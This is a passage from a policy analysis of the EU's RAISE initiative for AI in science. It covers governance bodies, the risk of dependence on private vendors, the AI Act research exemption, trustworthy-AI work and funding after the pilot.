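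The partners disclosed no timeline or budget, according to Reuters' *CERN and Mistral partner to build AI foundation models for physics* (2026), and their agreement is a statement of intent, not a contract. The Brussels Times reported that the Commission presented the partnership as part of its pledging initiative. CERN did not mention RAISE in its own announcement, and the two organisations may well have reached the agreement without the Commission. If so, the partnership is a good example of what RAISE wants to encourage, but it offers little evidence that the scheme can bring such projects about.

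### The risk of dependence

In the strategy that announced the call for pledges, the European Commission also warned about "vendor lock-in", meaning too much reliance on proprietary models from private and foreign companies. It said turning to private providers also increases industry's influence over research. A year later it accepted pledges from Nvidia and Google DeepMind, which would be among the hardest companies for scientists to replace.

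The Commission's case for including the largest technology companies is partly practical. They have their own teams for AI in science and already work with leading research institutions, so excluding them would hurt Europe's scientists. Private contributions also add resources that the public budget lacks. On international cooperation more generally, the Commission wants to be open while guarding against dependence in strategic areas.

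This is a reasonable position if the Commission is careful about the kind of help it accepts. A cash grant creates little dependence, because a laboratory can spend it with any supplier. Datasets and models that researchers can download and keep are nearly as safe, because they still work if the donor withdraws. Mistral releases many of its models in this form, and Enrica Porcari, CERN's chief information officer, said the aim of the physics partnership was to develop AI that the whole physics community could use and share. Cloud credits and free access to a closed model are riskier, because a laboratory may build its software and habits around them for years and then have to pay full price or start again.

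The public conditions for pledges deal more with donors' motives, which are hard to check, than with what researchers would keep when a pledge ends. The Commission could ask each donor to state how long its offer will last and whether scientists can move their data and models elsewhere afterwards. These terms will matter more if the gigafactories stay delayed, because if RAISE outgrows EuroHPC's machines, it will have few sources of computing power other than the companies the Commission warned about.

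## Who runs RAISE and how it fits into EU policy on AI

The Commission makes nearly all the decisions about RAISE. It writes the calls for proposals, awards the grants, chooses the scientific advisers and sets the conditions for private pledges. Research organisations, academics and national governments mostly propose, advise or coordinate.

| Body | Members | Role in RAISE | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
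| European Commission | Two commissioners and their departments | Designs the calls, awards grants, sets conditions for pledges | Decides |
| SCIANCE | 13 research organisations | Runs the first secretariat and drafts a research agenda | Proposes |
| Working groups | Experts chosen through an open call | Contribute to the research agenda | Propose |
| Academic advisory board | 10 to 15 academics | Recommends research priorities and forms of governance | Advises |
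| European Research Area | Member states, associated countries, research organisations | Aligns national policies and helps design the full RAISE | Coordinates |
| AI Board | Representatives of member states | Connects RAISE with wider AI policy | None over RAISE |

### The Commission and the member states

Commissioners Ekaterina Zaharieva, responsible for research, and Henna Virkkunen, responsible for technological sovereignty, share political responsibility for RAISE. The Commission's research and innovation department, where Liviu Stirbat heads a unit for AI in science, does much of the work, according to Science Business (2025). The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, wrote the analysis that accompanies the AI in Science Strategy. The Centre will evaluate scientific models with the Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose AI models under EU law.

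National governments spend far more on research than the Commission does but have less say in RAISE. Their officials vote on Horizon Europe's work programmes in a committee, which gave them some influence over the pilot's calls. Otherwise the Commission relies on the European Research Area, a long-standing effort to make national research systems work together, through which governments and research organisations coordinate their policies. One of their joint projects for 2025 to 2027 concerns AI in science.

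The Commission wants these governments to help design RAISE and to align their own research agendas with it. They can refuse, because the EU treaty lets the Union run research programmes but does not let it stop member states from running their own. The Commission acknowledges this limit in a footnote to the strategy.

The Commission also wants a link with the AI Board, a committee of national representatives that the AI Act created to help countries apply the law consistently. This could be useful, because different officials often handle AI regulation and research grants. But the Commission promises the board little more than information about what the research officials are doing. The target date for a fuller partnership with member states and companies is 2028.

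### The secretariat and its research agenda

The Commission set aside €3 million for a project to provide RAISE's first secretariat. The project, SCIANCE, began on 13 January 2026 under the European Science Foundation (ESF, *SCIANCE project kicks off*, 2026). Its 13 partners include the European Molecular Biology Laboratory, the German AI research centre DFKI, the Dutch physics institute Nikhef and OpenAIRE, which promotes open access to research.

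SCIANCE's main task is to write a Strategic Research and Innovation Agenda, which sets priorities for AI in science. According to CORDIS, the partners first survey how scientists already use AI, then identify long-term problems in each field where AI could speed up discovery. They also choose priorities for AI research that several fields could share, emphasising methods that are open, trustworthy and "frugal", meaning that they need relatively little computing power or data. A separate roadmap will set out how Europe's research infrastructure would have to improve to support this work.

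Ten working groups contribute to the agenda. Five cover scientific fields:

- Astronomy and fundamental physics
- Earth sciences
- Life sciences
- Materials science
- Social sciences and humanities

The other five deal with matters that concern every field, namely computing infrastructure, data science, experimental design, industry, and open science and trustworthy AI.

These fields only partly match those the pilot funds. Physics and history have a working group but no network of excellence, while agriculture has a network but no working group of its own. Materials science has both, and each will produce a research agenda, so the two teams will have to keep their agendas consistent.

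The agenda also comes too late to influence the first grants. The Commission had already chosen the winning networks when SCIANCE held a workshop on the agenda in Dublin in October 2026. This order was probably unavoidable if the pilot was to start quickly. The agenda could still guide the calls from 2028 onwards, but it will have to rank its priorities. Ten groups of specialists can easily agree on a list that includes everyone's favourite problem, but the Commission could use such a list to justify almost any call.

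SCIANCE is also preparing for RAISE's future beyond the pilot. One partner, Constructor University in Germany, is developing scenarios for RAISE's long-term growth, according to the university's *SCIANCE in action*. OpenAIRE leads a pilot RAISE Academy, which will train policymakers and research executives to put the agenda into practice, according to its *SCIANCE project kicks off* (2026).

Two websites connected to the RAISE Hub also opened around the time of the Dublin summit. Researchers can use the RAISE Forum to comment on the working groups' priorities and answer consultations. The RAISE Observatory collects information about AI in science, and OpenAIRE is contributing an observatory that uses its own database to map how scientists use AI.

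The Commission separately plans to measure progress by counting things like scientific publications, important foundation models, datasets and start-ups. These numbers are easy to collect but measure activity better than discovery. For example, the number of papers that use AI could rise simply because AI makes papers quicker to write.

### The academic advisory board

The Commission has been much slower to appoint its scientific advisers. In the strategy, it planned to set up a high-level academic advisory board by the end of 2025. It opened the call for applications on 15 June 2026 and closed it on 4 September, according to ERA Portal Austria's *Call for experts for RAISE High-Level Academic Advisory Board is closing soon* (2026). The board is at least eight months late, and the Commission does not appear to have named any members by early December.

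The board will have 10 to 15 leading academics, all with a PhD and strong expertise in AI science, according to Global Young Academy's *The European Commission is looking for AI experts*. They will advise on research priorities, governance, benchmarks and the conditions scientists need for their work, according to Digital Watch's *European Commission opens applications for RAISE AI research advisory board*. Their role is independent and advisory, so the Commission still decides on money and programmes.

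The delay has reduced what the board can influence. Before applications to join it closed, the Commission had designed all six of the pilot's calls and told the applicants for the two thematic networks whether they had won. An independent board might have questioned the choice of agriculture over medicine, or the small share for fundamental AI research, but it can now question such choices only for later calls.

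The EU's regulators have a much larger group of advisers, the AI Act's Scientific Panel. Its 60 independent experts serve two-year terms and advise the AI Office and national authorities, according to Cambridge University's Institute for Technology and Humanity. The Act also empowers the panel to alert the AI Office to dangerous general-purpose models. The RAISE board has no comparable law behind it, so its influence will depend on the standing of its members and on whether the Commission publishes their advice.

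### Process or structure

At the launch, Thomas Jørgensen of the European University Association called RAISE "a process rather than a structure" and said it could still be "anything to anybody". At that point, SCIANCE had not started work and the advisory board did not exist. Jørgensen wanted closer European coordination, but he pointed out that some fields most need better data, while others most need more computing power or more skilled people.

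The Commission considers RAISE's loose structure an advantage. It wants RAISE to grow in phases as new partners and resources arrive, because AI and the needs of scientists change quickly. *Towards a European Strategy for AI in science* (Gomez, 2025), a set of Commission slides, lists "organic structure & dynamic scaling" among RAISE's principles.

Jørgensen's point about the different needs of each field partly supports building RAISE in phases. A complete institute designed in 2025 would probably have served some disciplines well and others badly. But growing in phases works only if someone examines the results of one phase before designing the next. The Commission has given a date for building the full RAISE with its partners, but it has not said what the pilot must achieve first. Without such a test, the Commission could expand a scheme that has failed or, if money is short, abandon one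 that has worked.

Uncertainty about the next phase also makes planning hard for universities. A university may hire a postdoctoral researcher on a pilot grant, but it will be more reluctant to create a permanent post for a data specialist, whose work becomes more valuable the longer a shared dataset lasts. Kurt Deketelaere, secretary general of the League of European Research Universities, called the strategy "quite visionary" but said success would require "timely and sustained funding".

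### Neighbouring policies

RAISE is one of several EU measures on AI. The broadest, the AI Continent Action Plan of April 2025, covers computing sites, data, skills and the use of AI across the economy. The Apply AI Strategy, which the Commission adopted together with the AI in Science Strategy, promotes AI in industry and the public sector. It also created the Apply AI Alliance, a forum where companies, public bodies and academics discuss AI policy. The Commission expects RAISE's secretariat to work with this forum so that companies learn about useful research early.

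The AI Act is a binding law that sets rules for those who supply or use AI systems, with stricter duties for riskier uses. RAISE, by contrast, funds and coordinates research but does not regulate. Scientists who accept its grants must meet the conditions, but RAISE has no authority over other laboratories or over the companies that build the most powerful models.

### The research exemption and spin-off companies

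Much of the work RAISE funds falls outside the AI Act, which does not apply to AI systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. A separate exemption covers most research and testing on a product before it reaches the market. Both exemptions are meant to protect scientific freedom and spare researchers paperwork designed for commercial products.

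The word "solely" means that researchers can lose the exemption when they start a company. Suppose a university group trains a model to predict which chemical compounds damage the liver. The exemption protects its members as long as they use the model only in their own research, but not if they found a company and sell the model to hospitals as a guide to treatment.

A company that sells the same model to drug firms for use in their laboratories is harder to classify, because the model is a commercial product used for research. The European Commission mentions one such company, a Polish start-up whose software plans how to make complex molecules.

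The Commission left this question open in the strategy. It promised to analyse what the Act means for scientists, for example by assessing the exemption for spin-offs, and scheduled the work for the end of 2025. A spin-off without the exemption would not always face heavy duties, because many of the Act's strictest requirements apply only to high-risk uses, which include many medical ones. But a small company still has to find out which rules apply before it can tell investors what its product will cost.

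Some help is available without a change in the law. The Commission planned an AI Act Service Desk to answer questions. Every member state must also set up a regulatory sandbox, where companies can test a product under an authority's supervision before selling it. The Commission wants researchers to help design and run these sandboxes, which would be particularly useful to founders who have never dealt with a regulator.

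### Safe and trustworthy AI

In the strategy, the Commission promises that RAISE will support AI systems that are safe, reliable, explainable and compatible with human rights. Its reasons are practical as well as ethical. In one survey the Commission cites, 81% of researchers had concerns about AI models, including their accuracy, ethics, security or lack of transparency. Science Business reports that Elsevier published a survey of more than 3,000 researchers during the Copenhagen summit, in which 58% had used AI for work, but 39% called it unreliable and only 22% called it trustworthy.

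Most of RAISE's work in this area therefore concerns the reliability of research. At the Dublin summit, the Commission presented a new version of its *Living Guidelines on the Responsible Use of Generative AI in Research*, which it called the most extensive revision so far. The Brussels Times reported that the guidelines give researchers and their institutions practical advice on using generative AI responsibly and openly. The Commission says the spread of generative AI has made invented citations, unchecked text and plagiarism more common. Guidelines can help honest researchers avoid these mistakes, but universities and journals still have to deal with deliberate misconduct.

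The working group on open science and trustworthy AI has a wider task. Its 15 members come from institutions in 11 countries, according to *Open Science & Trustworthy AI*, a page on RAISE's website. They are considering how to make AI-assisted research reproducible, how to explain and check a model's results, and how rules on privacy and intellectual property should develop. They also want to maintain public trust in science that uses AI. Their conclusions will go into the SCIANCE agenda, so the group can influence future calls but cannot impose standards on laboratories.

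The Joint Research Centre is due to open a hub in 2027 to evaluate scientific AI models. Its staff would monitor models in strategically important fields, study existing benchmarks and possibly develop European measures of performance and trustworthiness. This could be one of the more valuable parts of the strategy because it would give scientists an independent comparison. A biologist choosing between two protein models now often has to rely on tests selected by the models' developers. The hub could also find that a model fails under conditions its developers did not test. However, the Commission does not propose to let the hub block a model or require changes.

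Misuse receives less attention. In the strategy, the European Commission says that biological models can already design new biological agents, and that their growing abilities require special measures against misuse. It refers providers of general-purpose models to the AI Act and its code of practice for guidance on assessing such risks. But the Act exempts specialised biological models built solely for research, even if they would be more useful than a general chatbot for designing a pathogen.

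Horizon Europe's ethics reviews provide some protection, but they cover only projects with EU funding, not similar models that laboratories build with national or private money. The planned evaluation hub could help fill this gap if its staff tested models for dangerous abilities as well as scientific performance, but the Commission has not committed to this.

None of the pilot's six calls is devoted to making AI itself safer. Such research is most likely to come from the "Science for AI" network, whose members will write its agenda and so have considerable influence over how much of their grant goes to safety. Explainable and reliable models would be useful to scientists in any case, but research on keeping very capable systems under human control has less immediate value for a materials laboratory. It may therefore need a specific place in the agenda to get much money.

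### What follows the pilot

The Commission's proposal for the next framework programme, which would fund a larger RAISE, also includes a "moonshot" on next-generation AI, meaning a large project with a single ambitious goal. Few details were available at the Copenhagen summit, but Stirbat said there that the project would go beyond large language models to AI based on physics or science. He described the aim as "preparing to lead for the next iteration" instead of trying to catch up with the companies that lead now.

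This strategy could suit Europe, which has strong basic research and relatively little computing power. If a new kind of AI needed less data and fewer chips, universities could again compete with the largest companies. But if language models remain the best basis for scientific AI, European researchers will still depend on companies elsewhere for their main tools. The Commission could reduce this risk by funding several competing approaches and comparing each with the best language models of the day.

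The European Parliament and national governments still have to agree on the programme, and every member state must approve the EU's overall budget for 2028 to 2034. The budget was still in dispute in November 2026, when EU leaders held their first summit on AI, also in Dublin. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and Mistral's Arthur Mensch briefed them (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU leaders meet in Dublin for the bloc’s first AI summit*). The dispute is holding up the gigafactories, but RAISE needs far less money, so governments could fund it even from a smaller budget. Still, the Commission cannot promise the networks a second grant until it knows how much money it will have.

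By the end of 2027, the Commission will report on how it has carried out the AI in Science Strategy. If the first networks start in early 2027, they will have worked for less than a year by then, and few will have important scientific results. The report could still show whether they have shared data, obtained computing time and brought in smaller laboratories. It would be more useful a few months earlier, while officials are still writing the calls for 2028.
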